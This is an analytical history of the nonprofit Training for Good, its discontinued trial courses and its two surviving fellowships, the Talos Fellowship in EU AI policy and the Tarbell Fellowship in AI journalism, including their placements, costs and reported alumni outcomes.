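# Training for Good and the fellowships it started: EU tech policy (Talos) and AI journalism (Tarbell)

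## The founding of Training for Good and its year of trial programmes, 2021–2022

Training for Good was a career-training nonprofit that Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson founded in 2021. It spent its first year trying out courses on subjects as different as salary negotiation and grantmaking, and dropped nearly all of them. It kept only its fellowships, which pay people early in their careers and help them into jobs that are hard to get. One fellowship, for European AI policy, continues today as the Talos Fellowship. The other, for journalists, grew into the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

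The founders came from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has its own funders, charities and career advice. According to Arcadia Impact, a London careers group inspired by EA, the movement's members favour problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator within EA, matches would-be founders with ideas for charities, trains them and arranges their first funding. For its 2021 round, it received more than 2,000 applications, put 27 graduates through a two-month course and launched five charities, including one focused on farmed shrimp and one on alcohol taxation. It offered the five charities a total of $537,000. Training for Good got the largest share, $175,000.

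The idea for a training charity came from the incubator, Charity Entrepreneurship. Its *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* lists "EA training" as one of three recommendations. In a post on the incubator's plans, Savoie and Agarwalla explained that a "meta" charity has its impact indirectly, by helping other people do good. They were optimistic about such charities but had concerns about evaluating them. A charity that trains people has to find out what its trainees would have done anyway, and Training for Good had this difficulty throughout.

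Thompson, who worked half-time, had the most experience in the training business. He had co-founded the Entrepreneurs Academy in Ireland and spent over ten years training managers in large companies. Crosson had studied mathematics and English literature at Trinity College Dublin, taught in a primary school for two years and trained volunteers at a student mental health service. Van Putten had worked as a management consultant, directed EA Netherlands and helped launch a ten-month programme on better decision-making at the Dutch foreign ministry.

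### The launch plan

Training for Good's founders argued that the movement had many willing people but too few skills, and that training could supply them. By their count it had over 6,000 committed members, most of whom wanted careers that did a lot of good, and many could not find a suitable role. Meanwhile, the movement's money had grown faster than its skills. The founders cited an estimate by Ben Todd, a writer on careers within the movement, that donors had committed around $46 billion to long-term causes and to building the movement itself. Spending that money well would take researchers, managers and grantmakers the movement did not have.

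Training would help only if a course could supply what employers lacked, and the founders conceded that it might not be the best answer. Their limited evidence came from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work on behalf of animals, which had compared its online course with one-to-one advice calls. The results weakly suggested that the calls helped each participant slightly more, but that the course was slightly more cost-effective. The founders therefore called their first year an "exploration year", when learning what worked would come before direct results.

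They began with a list of more than 40 possible programmes and scored each against seven weighted criteria.

| Criterion | What the founders asked | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trainability | Can we successfully train people in this? | 27% |
| Ease of measurement | Are the results clear and measurable? | 17% |
| Personal fit | Does our team suit this programme? | 15% |
| Speed of feedback | How soon will we know if it worked? | 14% |
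| Theory of change | Do we believe the steps from training to impact? | 12% |
| Recruitment | Can we attract enough suitable applicants? | 12% |
| Neglectedness | How poorly do others already cover this? | 8% |

The weights add up to 105%. If the founders forgot to rescale them, the ranking stays the same, but a misprint in one figure could change it. The choice of criteria matters more. Trainability, team fit and recruitment account for 54 of the 105 points, and ease and speed of measurement for another 31. No criterion measures how much good a programme would do. The founders estimated that separately with back-of-the-envelope calculations, but only for the ten leading ideas. This is defensible in a year meant for learning, but a valuable idea that was slow or hard to measure could drop out before anyone estimated its value.

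Training for Good chose four pilots: salary negotiation for people who "earn to give" (take well-paid jobs in order to donate), career planning for civil servants, grantmaking, and a week-long retreat to draw experienced executives into the movement. The founders put the chance of dropping at least one at about 65%. In their later account of the year, they left out the retreat and listed three programmes that were not among the original four: coaching, a critique contest and a bootcamp for entrepreneurs. The EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which they came to value most, was not one of the four pilots either.

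### What the programmes did

Training for Good offered its salary negotiation course, Negotiating for Good, as a three-hour online workshop in February 2022 with a practice session two weeks later. Participants prepared a case for a raise, planned their counter-offers and rehearsed the conversation in role play. The course was free, but the organisers asked everyone to pledge at least half of any raise to effective charities. About 25 people had attended an earlier round in late 2021, and 35 took part in 2022.

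The later group rated the course 9.1 out of 10, and their confidence in their negotiating skills rose from 2.3 to 3 out of 5. Even so, Training for Good concluded in November 2022 that it could not tell whether the course did more good than harm. A raise makes a job harder to leave. It might keep someone who donates modestly from moving to a charity or a research post, or keep someone suited to quantitative trading or founding a company from making that move and donating far more. In either case, the loss from not moving would far outweigh the gain from the raise. A survey of confidence would not detect this, because the participants who stayed because of a raise could be the most satisfied.

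Impact Grantmaking failed more clearly. Training for Good's *Impact Grantmaking* describes a planned eight-week course for up to about 20 people with some knowledge of a field, ending in a recommendation on how to spend $50,000 of real money. Trainees would use the grant to support a recipient that large funders had missed, which would demonstrate their judgement and get them hired. The founders hoped that within six months roughly five to nine of the 20 would be working at foundations of various kinds.

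The pilot had about ten participants and no money to give. Training for Good reported that most participants could not see how the exercises applied to the real world, and thought this was the main reason the pilot was largely unsuccessful. Without a grant at the end, trainees had little to show an employer beyond a written exercise.

A lack of money may not have been the only problem. While designing the course, Crosson, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Cillian_, spoke with about 20 grantmakers. They broadly agreed that an excellent grantmaker is a strong generalist who has first learned a particular field well, and an eight-week, part-time course cannot provide that knowledge. The organisation's third reason for stopping was that a regranting scheme funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had probably done more to diversify funding than the course could. The organisation published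 this explanation four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

In the Red Team Challenge, 35 people worked in ten teams, each of which picked an influential idea within effective altruism and looked for its flaws. *Apply for Red Team Challenge* (Cillian_, 2022) describes a short workshop followed by four weeks of independent work, about 16 hours per person, with experienced researchers judging the results. Participants were meant to test whether research suited them and to publish something, and some teams did post their critiques. Crosson had expected to repeat the contest one to four times a year, but it ended after one round. The only reason the organisation gave was its change of focus.

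Two smaller programmes left even less evidence of their results. Capacity Ventures was a three-day online bootcamp for about ten aspiring entrepreneurs who had all reached the last stages of Charity Entrepreneurship's selection process. They were to carry out their own project over one to six months and plan how to learn the skills they lacked. Training for Good published no results from the bootcamp. *Apply for Professional Coaching* (Cillian_ and Thompson, 2022) announced a coaching scheme of four hour-long sessions over three months. The scheme subsidised 20 leaders and promising individuals. One forum reader asked how this differed from applying to the coaches directly. By November, Training for Good was pointing people to a list of the movement's growing number of coaches.

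Of the courses Training for Good gave up, Impactful Policy Careers continued the longest. It began in December 2021 as a two-day workshop and became a four-week online course in March 2022, in which participants compared policy jobs and wrote a career plan. Training for Good said it had seen "several" participants move into policy roles, but gave no number. It then handed the course to three volunteers, two of them former participants. Their report, *What We've Learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers Workshop Series* (von Knebel, Jacobs and Wilke, 2023), is more detailed than anything Training for Good published on its other courses. It describes a round of about 70 people in late 2022. Of the 27 who answered the exit survey, 14 had changed their short-term plans, and the average number of job applications they were considering had risen from 1.3 to 2.1.

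The organisers warned that only people who stayed involved had replied to the survey. The two figures also came from different sources, 1.3 from the application form and 2.1 from the survey. If the form's average covered everyone who applied, part of the increase may only reflect that keener people stayed to the end.

An organisation named Impactful Policy Careers was still recruiting in 2026, though it does not present itself as the successor to this course. *Impactful Policy Careers Accelerator* (2024), published by Animal Advocacy Careers, used the same name to announce a fully funded week in Brussels on food and farming policy, and did not mention Training for Good. The present organisation uses the same website as that accelerator. It invited applications for a global health week in Brussels in September and October 2026, with 20 places. It reported that over half of its 2025 alumni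 had found relevant policy roles within six months and were unlikely to have got them otherwise, but offered no comparison to support the second claim. The name and purpose survive in a different format, but a direct link to the 2021 workshop remains unproven.

### The missing control groups

At its launch, Training for Good expected that by September 2022 its trainees would be entering better careers, improving their plans or having more impact in their existing jobs, in each case compared with "similar control groups". If this did not happen, it would consider giving up on training or closing down. It also expected the salary course to bring effective organisations $20,000 to $22,000 that they would not otherwise have received.

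The November 2022 update reports attendance, satisfaction scores, one before-and-after rating of confidence and a few job changes that participants credited in part to a course. It has no control group and no figure for money donated. With cohorts of ten to 35 people, a comparison would have detected only large effects, and a founder running six programmes might reasonably have skipped it. As a result, though, nobody can say whether the courses failed. Training for Good closed most of them because something else looked better, and it did not expect to write up detailed lessons soon.

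### The turn to fellowships

In November 2022 Training for Good announced that it would run only fellowships that put people directly into the first stage of a high-impact career. Two were public, in EU technology policy and in journalism, and a third was in preparation. The main evidence for this approach was the EU programme's first cohort, from which six or seven fellows (the update gives both figures) had gone to European think tanks. Their placements were still under way, so the organisation made its decision knowing that fellows could get placements, but not who would stay.

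Training for Good's theory of change, its account of how its activities lead to the results it wants, became shorter. A planning course works only if participants form a good plan, act on it, apply and get hired, and some drop out at each step. If half of them got through each step, about 6% would complete all four, whereas 25% would complete a process with only two. A fellowship selects people who are in the first five years of a career or switching to a new one, pays them a stipend, provides training and a mentor, and arranges an entry-level position for many of them. Fellows still have to get from a temporary placement to a lasting job.

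The founders chose policy and journalism on the basis of a "portfolio" argument. If fewer of the movement's people work in policy or the press than would be ideal, moving some there improves the overall spread across careers, even if nobody knows which career is best. The founders gave three reasons for spreading out: returns diminish as a path fills up, trying a neglected path yields information about it, and different people suit different work. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on knowing which paths have too few people, and the update doesn't include a count of people in each. Favouring neglected paths was also a reversal, since neglectedness had carried the least weight of the seven criteria a year earlier.

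Faster feedback was another attraction. The founders expected to see within about six months whether fellows were getting full-time offers. This was useful for running a programme, but it could not settle whether the programme was worth its cost, because an offer does not show what the fellow would have done otherwise. The organisation's own measure, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 profile *Training for Good*, was career changes adjusted for impact and for what would have happened anyway. That measure typically lags by twelve months or more, and there was still "little reliable data" on it.

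In the update, the founders said that excelling at placements did not seem to require expertise in the careers themselves. They saw the work as finding suitable careers and openings, brokering arrangements with hosts and mentors, and vetting candidates. They thought they were unusually good at brokering and expected to become excellent at vetting.

Their own first year only partly supports this. Participants in the policy workshops "overwhelmingly praised" the guest speakers, according to von Knebel and colleagues, so the expertise mattered a great deal, but organisers could bring it in for an evening. Both fellowships did the same with outside lecturers and mentors. Vetting applicants is harder to hand to outsiders. The same three organisers acknowledged that they could not predict who would benefit most, and gave this as a reason for admitting people liberally. A fellowship with a dozen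 paid places cannot do that, and telling a promising policy analyst from a merely keen one takes some knowledge of policy.

Van Putten's later career supports the founders' view. He now runs the School for Moral Ambition, a Dutch nonprofit whose *Food Transition Fellowship* offers seven-month paid placements in Brussels and has sister programmes in tax fairness and tobacco control. The brokering model can evidently be used in different fields, though this doesn't show that the programmes work well. EU policy was also not entirely new to him in 2022, since he had worked with the Dutch government. Journalism was a fairer test of the founders' view, because none of the three listed any experience in it when they launched.

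## The EU Tech Policy Fellowship and its continuation as the Talos Fellowship, 2022–2026

Training for Good launched the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2022. A new organisation, Talos, took it over in 2024 and renamed it the Talos Fellowship. The programme now admits about 50 people a year and pays some of them to spend several months at a think tank.

### Why Brussels

The first fellows started in the summer of 2022, a year after the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act and before the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text. Training for Good believed that people worried about AI risk were neglecting EU policy. When it announced the 2023 round, it said fellows might influence the last stages of the Act or a later revision, work on the technical standards that would follow, help with enforcement, or promote international cooperation on matters such as export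 controls. Much of this work would begin only after the law had passed, so fellows who missed the negotiations could still be useful.

The organisers also hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad. A company that must follow the rules to sell in Europe may find it simpler to follow them everywhere, and other governments may copy them. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If AI rules spread the same way, a few well-placed people in Brussels could affect products used around the world. In a fundraising appeal from about the end of 2025, Talos Network argued that this was already happening, saying that the Act and its codes of practice had influenced laws in some US states and that the leading AI companies were adjusting their internal processes to European standards.

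Chiara Gerosa, Talos's fellowship director, was less sure. In *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*, Gerosa pointed out that the GDPR spread before governments saw AI as a geopolitical issue, and asked whether Europe was now too small to make everyone else follow its rules. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital products and services. Gerosa concluded that it needed its own AI infrastructure, investment and expertise, and saw the fellowship as a way to find some of the people it needed. On this view, the fellowship could be worth running even if other countries didn't adopt European rules, though it would achieve less.

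The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, according to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment in Ukraine*. CEPS is a Brussels think tank and was one of the fellowship's first hosts. The delay matters to the fellowship's rationale because Training for Good had called enforcement a prerequisite for any Brussels effect.

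### From application to placement

EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)* describes the application process for the spring 2026 round. Applicants sent a CV and answered short essay questions. Shortlisted applicants spent about 90 minutes on a test task and 30 on an automated interview. Talos staff then held live interviews and made offers, and a think tank could interview a fellow before agreeing to a placement. Talos strongly preferred EU citizens because many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are open only to them.

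The fellowship began with an eight-week online course, from late January to mid-March. Each week fellows did set readings and heard from a guest speaker, and during the course each wrote a policy brief for publication. The readings started with forecasts of what advanced AI will be able to do and the risks it may bring. They then compared regulation in the EU, the United States and China, before covering Europe's other digital laws, its industrial strategy, national security, international bodies and the effects of AI on the economy. An earlier draft, Training for Good's *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, gave a fifth of the course to cybersecurity, but by 2026 the subject no longer had its own week.

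Fellows then spent a week in Brussels for talks, role-playing workshops and networking events. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes the spring 2025 summit. Mason-Williams, a doctoral student, heard from staff of the EU AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most capable models, and practised pitching a new policy. The week ended with drinks on the Place du Luxembourg, where Brussels policy staff traditionally meet. The socialising was meant to help fellows make contacts. When Training for Good announced the first round, it argued that many strong candidates never applied for technology policy jobs because they lacked contacts, application skills or confidence.

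After the summit, some fellows start a paid placement of four to six months. Talos pays for the placements, so hosts do not have to fund a salary. Hosts have included The Future Society, the OECD's AI policy group, the Ada Lovelace Institute, SaferAI and the Simon Institute. Three fellows joined the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, according to its *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Thomas van Damme joined the foresight team to work on scenarios for the future of AI, and Jonathan Jacqueminet and Zoe Kratira joined the advanced AI team. Fellows who apply for a placement but do not get one move to the "training track", which consists of the course, the summit and career coaching.

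The programme has kept this basic order since 2022, but the length of each stage and the help for fellows without a placement have changed. The table draws on Training for Good's first two announcements, on Jan-Willem van Putten's *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* (2023), and on two later listings, EU Bubble Jobs and Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024).

| Round | Online course | Time in Brussels | Placement | Without a placement |
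|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 weeks planned, 8 in practice | 1 week | 3–4 months | 1 paid month of help with job applications |
| 2023 | 6–7 weeks planned | 2 separate weeks | About 5 months | 1 paid month of help with job applications |
| Winter 2024 | 8 weeks | 10 days | 4–6 months | Coaching |
| Spring 2025 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months | Coaching |
| Spring 2026 | 8 weeks | 7 days | 4–6 months | Training track |

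In the first two years, the second track was for people who wanted to work for the Commission or in party politics. They received a stipend for a month while they applied for jobs, and the organisers gave feedback on their CVs and trained them for interviews. The 2024 announcement offered coaching but no longer mentioned a paid month. For those on placements, the usual stipend rose from €1,250–€1,750 a month in 2022 to as much as €2,250 in 2024. The first two rounds admitted only EU citizens, but by 2025 Talos let exceptional candidates from elsewhere apply if they had at least three years of relevant experience. By then the fellowship also offered a specialisation in international AI governance.

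### Growth and the split from Training for Good

The first cohort had 12 fellows. According to Training for Good's November 2022 update, six were on placements at think tanks, four had received help applying to the Commission and other organisations, and two were using what they had learned for other goals, such as a doctorate at Stanford. The update also gives a figure of seven placements, which is probably a mistake because the other numbers add up to 12. On average, the fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 4.9 out of 5.

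By December 2023 the total had reached about 30 fellows. Training for Good then began running two cohorts a year, and about a year later the fellowship had 66 graduates. Most of them probably never had a placement, only an eight-week course, a week in Brussels and some coaching. Charity Entrepreneurship's 2023 profile counted 13 think-tank placements, enough for fewer than half of the first 30 or so fellows. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad mentioned 17 existing placements and planned for 35 to 40 fellows over the next two cohorts.

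In December 2023 Training for Good advertised for two people to launch the fellowship as a separate organisation, the "Talos Institute". In Greek myth, Talos was a bronze automaton that protected Europa. The new executive director would be free to expand beyond the fellowship, for instance into biosecurity, events for policymakers or in-house research. The organisation became Talos Network, and its main activities are still training, placements and an alumni network.

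Talos took longer than planned to find a lasting leader. Around the start of 2025, Conrad, then its talent lead, wrote that Cillian Crosson was interim executive director and would soon leave to concentrate on Tarbell. Talos was looking for a chief executive again, and it is unclear whether anyone had held the post since the previous search. Conrad appears to have taken over since then. Happenstance's *David Conrad*, an automatically compiled profile from mid-2026, lists Conrad as managing director.

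The largest addition since the split is the Policy Leaders Programme, which Talos planned for people with ten or more years of experience. In the version it opened in 2026, people with at least eight years of experience could apply for a 12-month placement, and those with at least 12 years could train alongside their existing jobs, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). The online course ran on Thursdays from 10 September to 22 October, with a Brussels summit in early October. Placements in Brussels pay €5,000 a month, or €60,000 over the year, though Talos had earlier told donors that €50,000 would fund one.

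Talos hopes that experienced people can lead teams or found organisations almost at once, whereas a graduate would need years. It acknowledges that this is untested. Evidence will take time, since a year-long placement starting after the October summit will not end until late 2027. The original fellowship has continued alongside the new programme. The spring 2026 cohort's placements were due to end in October, and applications for the next cohort closed on 27 April. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) announced a further grant to the fellowship.

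### What the alumni went on to do

Talos Network reported in its appeal that 58 of 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) had moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Their employers include the EU AI Office, the UK government's AI institute, the OECD, the research organisation RAND Europe, CEPS and national parliaments. Since fewer than half of fellows seem to have had placements, many of those on the training track must also have found such jobs, or already been close to getting them.

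The 70% figure is based on 83 alumni, but the same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people. Talos most likely left out the latest cohort, who had barely had time to change jobs. It had 66 graduates at the start of 2025 and about 20 more that spring, for a total of about 86, which is close to 83. But if Talos instead left out people it had lost touch with, and none of them had moved into the field, the true rate would be below 58%. The appeal does not report how long alumni stayed in their roles or how many already worked on AI policy when they applied.

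Talos's earlier target was also lower. Conrad's goals for 2030 were more than 400 graduates and more than 200 moves into AI policy careers, or about half of graduates. Either the fellowship has done much better than its staff expected, or the 70% is higher because it includes AI safety roles as well as policy ones.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. Its *Survey results* (2025) lists the programmes that several respondents recommended for building skills. The introductory courses of BlueDot, a training organisation, come first and Talos second, ahead of the MATS research programme and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Talos cited the survey to donors as independent validation, saying that employers had ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. This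 overstates the result, because the list covers AI safety in general and 80,000 Hours did not publish how many people named each programme. With 38 respondents, one or two answers could separate second place from fourth. Second place is still a good result for a small European programme on a list that includes larger and older ones.

Other survey findings support Talos's case more. Employers said they had trouble finding people with policy experience and European citizens who understood AI, and the fellowship tries to produce both. The survey is less encouraging for the Policy Leaders Programme, because respondents suggested that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone to start having an impact. But Talos says its host organisations see a shortage of senior people as a major bottleneck. Both could be true if think tanks can train junior staff but have too few people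 to manage them.

There is much less evidence that alumni have changed policy than that they hold policy jobs. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's profile, some alumni were advising members of the European Parliament and "key institutions" on the AI Act, and one had co-founded a think tank that worked with the UN. The profile gave no names and identified no provision that alumni had changed. Talos said in its appeal that fellows often write papers that "steer the conversation in Brussels", but it cited none.

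The public record includes some work by named fellows. After the fellowship, Mason-Williams presented a paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper described how unreliable AI research can mislead policymakers, and recommended that researchers register their experiments in advance, use proper statistical tests and report negative results. It concerns research standards more than the Act itself. The clearest named link to the Act's code of practice is a staff member, Francesca Sheeka, who worked on the code at SaferAI before leading the fellowship's EU policy work. Conrad did not describe her as a former fellow.

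Influence on a law is hard to document because dozens of officials, lobbyists and researchers may comment on a single clause, and civil servants rarely sign their drafts. But Talos could publish case studies that show what an alumnus proposed, who adopted it and what the final text contained. Without them, the main evidence for its claim to shape policy is where its alumni work.

### The cost of a career move

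Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026, or about €50,000 for each of roughly 50 fellows. If 70% of them move into the field, the same share as past alumni, each move costs about €71,000. If half of those people would have moved anyway, each additional move costs about €143,000.

These figures overstate the cost of the fellowship alone, because the budget also covers the Policy Leaders Programme and the alumni network. Talos put the direct cost of a six-month placement at €20,000 and of a summit place at €1,000. Providing both to all 50 fellows would cost €1.05 million, well under half the budget. The more important unknown is how many fellows would have moved anyway, and the share of one half assumed here is only an illustration.

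The share could be high. According to Mason-Williams, the spring 2025 round took 20 people from "thousands of applicants". Anyone who gets through such a selection is probably able and determined enough to find another way in. But Talos recruits many people at the start of their careers, when a paid placement may decide which field they enter, and some could not afford to spend months at a think tank without a stipend.

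Talos could narrow the range by following up the applicants who just missed selection. If 60% of them had AI policy jobs two years later, the fellowship would have added little to its fellows' rate of 70%. If only 20% did, the case for the fellowship would be strong. Interviewers presumably pick the better candidates, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be far more informative than the 70% alone.

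A reader of Talos's appeal also asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. The answer depends on the type of job. A placement that Talos pays for adds a worker the think tank might not have been able to afford. A permanent post at the AI Office would exist anyway, so the fellowship's contribution there is the difference between its alumnus and the next candidate. That difference may be large if employers are right that Europeans who know about AI are scarce.

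Training for Good said in its November 2022 update that it planned to estimate how much the programme added to each fellow's lifetime impact. It would claim only part of the credit, since hosts, mentors and funders also contribute to a fellow's career. Such estimates are largely guesswork, and the organisation planned an external review to guard against its own "motivated reasoning". The review would help it decide whether to expand each programme, keep it at its current size or close it.

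The review was due between July and December 2023, and Charity Entrepreneurship's profile later gave the date as October. In December 2023, Training for Good said it expected to publish the results in early 2024. It had already decided to double the fellowship to two cohorts a year, based on what it called "initial indicators". No published results have been found, and it is unclear whether the reviewers finished their work. Two years later, Talos cited the 80,000 Hours survey in its track record for donors but did not mention the review.

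## The Tarbell Fellowship and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2022–2026

Training for Good's other public fellowship, the Tarbell Fellowship, initially had a much broader focus than AI. In 2022 it offered a year of support to early-career journalists who wanted to cover global poverty, animal welfare or existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). It is named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist whose investigation of Standard Oil helped lead to the company's break-up in 1911.

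In its November 2022 update, Training for Good argued that journalists could encourage governments to adopt better policies, hold powerful people to account and inspire readers to act. Each fellow would receive $35,000 to $50,000, depending on location and personal circumstances, and speak with a mentor every two weeks. The mentors had worked at outlets such as the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and the BBC. Fellows would also train together online every week and attend workshops and talks in Oxford for the first two weeks of March 2023.

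These terms gave fellows money and advice but no job in a newsroom, so they had no guaranteed place to publish. That was odd, because the same update presented direct entry into a first job as the main advantage of fellowships over courses.

More than 950 people applied for up to ten places in the first round of the Tarbell Fellowship, and Training for Good chose seven. When the fellowship advertised its second round, three of the seven were at *TIME*, one was at Coda and one was freelancing with the *New Yorker*, but the advertisement did not mention the other two.

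Anna Gordon, one of the fellows at *TIME*, started there in May 2023, according to The Org's online career profile *Anna Gordon*. Gordon had already held a Pulitzer Center reporting fellowship and published a story in Al Jazeera on deaths in childbirth in rural Kenya, and so might have reached a national magazine without Tarbell's help. At *TIME*, Gordon wrote breaking news, questioned Senator Bernie Sanders about drug prices and interviewed the families of Israeli hostages. Little of this work falls under the fellowship's three subjects, which is unsurprising when an editor assigns the stories. It is unclear where most of the seven work now.

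### The narrowing to AI

The round that began in March 2024 was for journalists covering emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". The Tarbell Fellowship argued that AI could cause a catastrophe if researchers lost control of it or malicious people used it as a weapon, and that persuasive misinformation could undermine democracy. The fellowship thought these dangers received far less attention than they deserved. It gave no reason for dropping poverty and animal welfare. Focusing on a single subject had practical advantages, since all the fellows could take the same course, and an editor with nobody to cover AI had a clear reason to want a fellow.

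The fellowship also began arranging nine-month newsroom placements, which brought it into line with the EU programme. The terms no longer mentioned a mentor, perhaps because fellows would now have an editor. The table shows how the offer changed. The 2026 terms come from the Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025), and the 2027 terms from the Center's *Fellowship*.

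| Start | Training | Summit | Newsroom placement | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Weekly sessions and a mentor | 2 weeks, Oxford | None promised | $35,000–$50,000 |
| March 2024 | 8 weeks, about 10 hours a week | 2 weeks, Oxford | 9 months | $35,000–$50,000 |
| June 2025 | 10 weeks | 1 week, San Francisco | 9 months | Up to $50,000 |
| June 2026 | 10 weeks | 1 week, San Francisco Bay Area | 9 months | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 |
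| June 2027 | About 3 months including the summit, full-time | 1 week | 9 months | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 |

The description of the ideal applicant also changed. For 2025, the Tarbell Fellowship sought people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A year later, it sought people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology, a description that could also fit sceptics.

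In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an employee gave two reasons for supporting people with different views. The first was that Tarbell is probably wrong about some things and would not find out if it only backed people who agreed with it. The second was that if it placed a journalist worried about extinction at every outlet and had them all write about superintelligence, critics would rightly accuse it of manipulating the press. The employee wrote that Tarbell often funds reporting it disagrees with.

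Tarbell has its own view of AI's risks, however. In a September 2025 appeal on the donation site Manifund, the Tarbell Center said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who deeply understand AI's risks to society. It listed journalists' scepticism about those risks as one reason the press might fail to cover AI with enough urgency, and attributed the scepticism mainly to how few of them had studied the evidence. Tarbell can hold this view and still support open-minded reporting, as long as it equally welcomes fellows who study the evidence and remain unconvinced.

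### A fellow's year

Applications for the 2027–28 fellowship opened on 28 September 2026, with a deadline of 22 November. Applicants who pass the first stage do a work test in December or January, followed by an interview with Tarbell, which pays the fellows. Newsrooms, whose editors will direct the fellows' work, then interview the remaining candidates in February and March. Most fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, because Tarbell and its partners rarely sponsor visas.

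The online course runs from 7 June to 6 August 2027 and includes guest lectures and graded assignments on AI and journalism. In 2024 fellows could fit the course around a job, but it is now full-time, and the Tarbell Center does not allow fellows to study for a degree alongside it. The summit is provisionally set for 16 to 20 August, and Tarbell pays for travel and accommodation.

From September to May, fellows work as reporters in a newsroom. Hosts in 2025 included *TIME*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *South China Morning Post*, and specialist publications such as ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. Tarbell's partners now include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Scientific American* and *Fortune*. A reporter whose salary someone else pays appeals to an outlet short of money. Tarbell may extend a placement for another year, which gives the fellow more time to build a record but also delays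 the newsroom's decision about whether the job is worth paying for from its own budget.

### How many stay in journalism

By September 2025 Tarbell had arranged 25 placements, including Harry Booth's at *TIME* and Aisha Down's at the *Guardian*. It reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. The others were freelancing, had accepted a 12-month extension that Tarbell paid for, or had left journalism for work it called impactful.

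The 42% probably describes fewer than 25 alumni, because some of the 25 placements were only just beginning. If so, it must mean five people out of 12, eight out of 19 or ten out of 24. It isn't directly comparable with Talos's 70%, because Talos counts any job that contributes to AI policy or safety, while Tarbell leaves out freelancers and everyone who moved to another field.

Rising stipends have made each of these careers more expensive to start. Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, five of them senior. At the 2027 rates, a group like that would receive $1.7 million to $2.5 million. If 42% of them went on to newsroom jobs, the stipends alone would be about $200,000 to $295,000 per job. This calculation leaves out the stories fellows publish throughout their placements, which are much of what the money buys.

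The best evidence about the quality of that work comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Several fellows had interviewed Hobbhahn for articles. Hobbhahn wrote in a comment on the appeal that the fellows had read the papers they asked about, made fewer factual errors than most journalists and often asked critical questions. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time and works on the risks it wants reporters to understand, so is not a neutral judge. But a researcher can recognise factual errors whatever an article concludes.

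In a November 2025 review, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether people trying to report on technology needed fellowships, since such reporting was growing anyway. He still favoured giving Tarbell more money because better journalism was useful and the sum per person was small, though that sum has since grown. The review appears in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants.

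### What became of Training for Good

Both successor organisations used the Training for Good name after the programmes separated. Tarbell operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA [doing business as] Training for Good", according to a page headed *Tarbell* on the donation site Every.org, apparently from 2024. Players Philanthropy Fund was Tarbell's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds donations for a project without its own charitable status. Talos called itself "formerly Training for Good".

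This is most likely because Talos and Tarbell inherited different parts of the organisation. Talos took over its oldest surviving programme, while Tarbell raised money through an American account still in Training for Good's name. In the United States, at least, Training for Good was by then a trading name rather than a separate charity, so its founders could stop using the name without formally closing an organisation there. They do not seem to have announced that Training for Good had ended.

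Tarbell later became its own charity. Another Every.org page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. as an independent American public charity with its own tax number. The page has the same matched fundraiser as the September 2025 appeal, which suggests that Tarbell left its sponsor between 2024 and late 2025.

Of the three founders, Cillian Crosson is Tarbell's executive director and also led Talos for a time. Jan-Willem van Putten co-founded The School for Moral Ambition with the author Rutger Bregman and is its executive director. The school planned more than 20 places on its European fellowships for 2026. Van Putten wrote in *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians* that most of the first European cohort stayed in the field. It is unclear what the third founder, Steve Thompson, did next.

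All three organisations have since moved away from Training for Good's focus on people in their first five years of work. Van Putten's fellows typically have at least five years of experience, Talos has its Policy Leaders Programme, and Tarbell now requires senior fellows to have seven years of experience. Experienced people can do more for a host straight away, but they cost more, and their existing careers might have taken them into the field without a fellowship.

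The founders believed that running placements did not require expertise in the career itself. They started the journalism fellowship as outsiders, but brought in journalists to expand it. Tarbell's partnerships director, Leah Harrison, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits its publication Transformer, was a news editor at the *Economist*.

### From reporters to newsrooms

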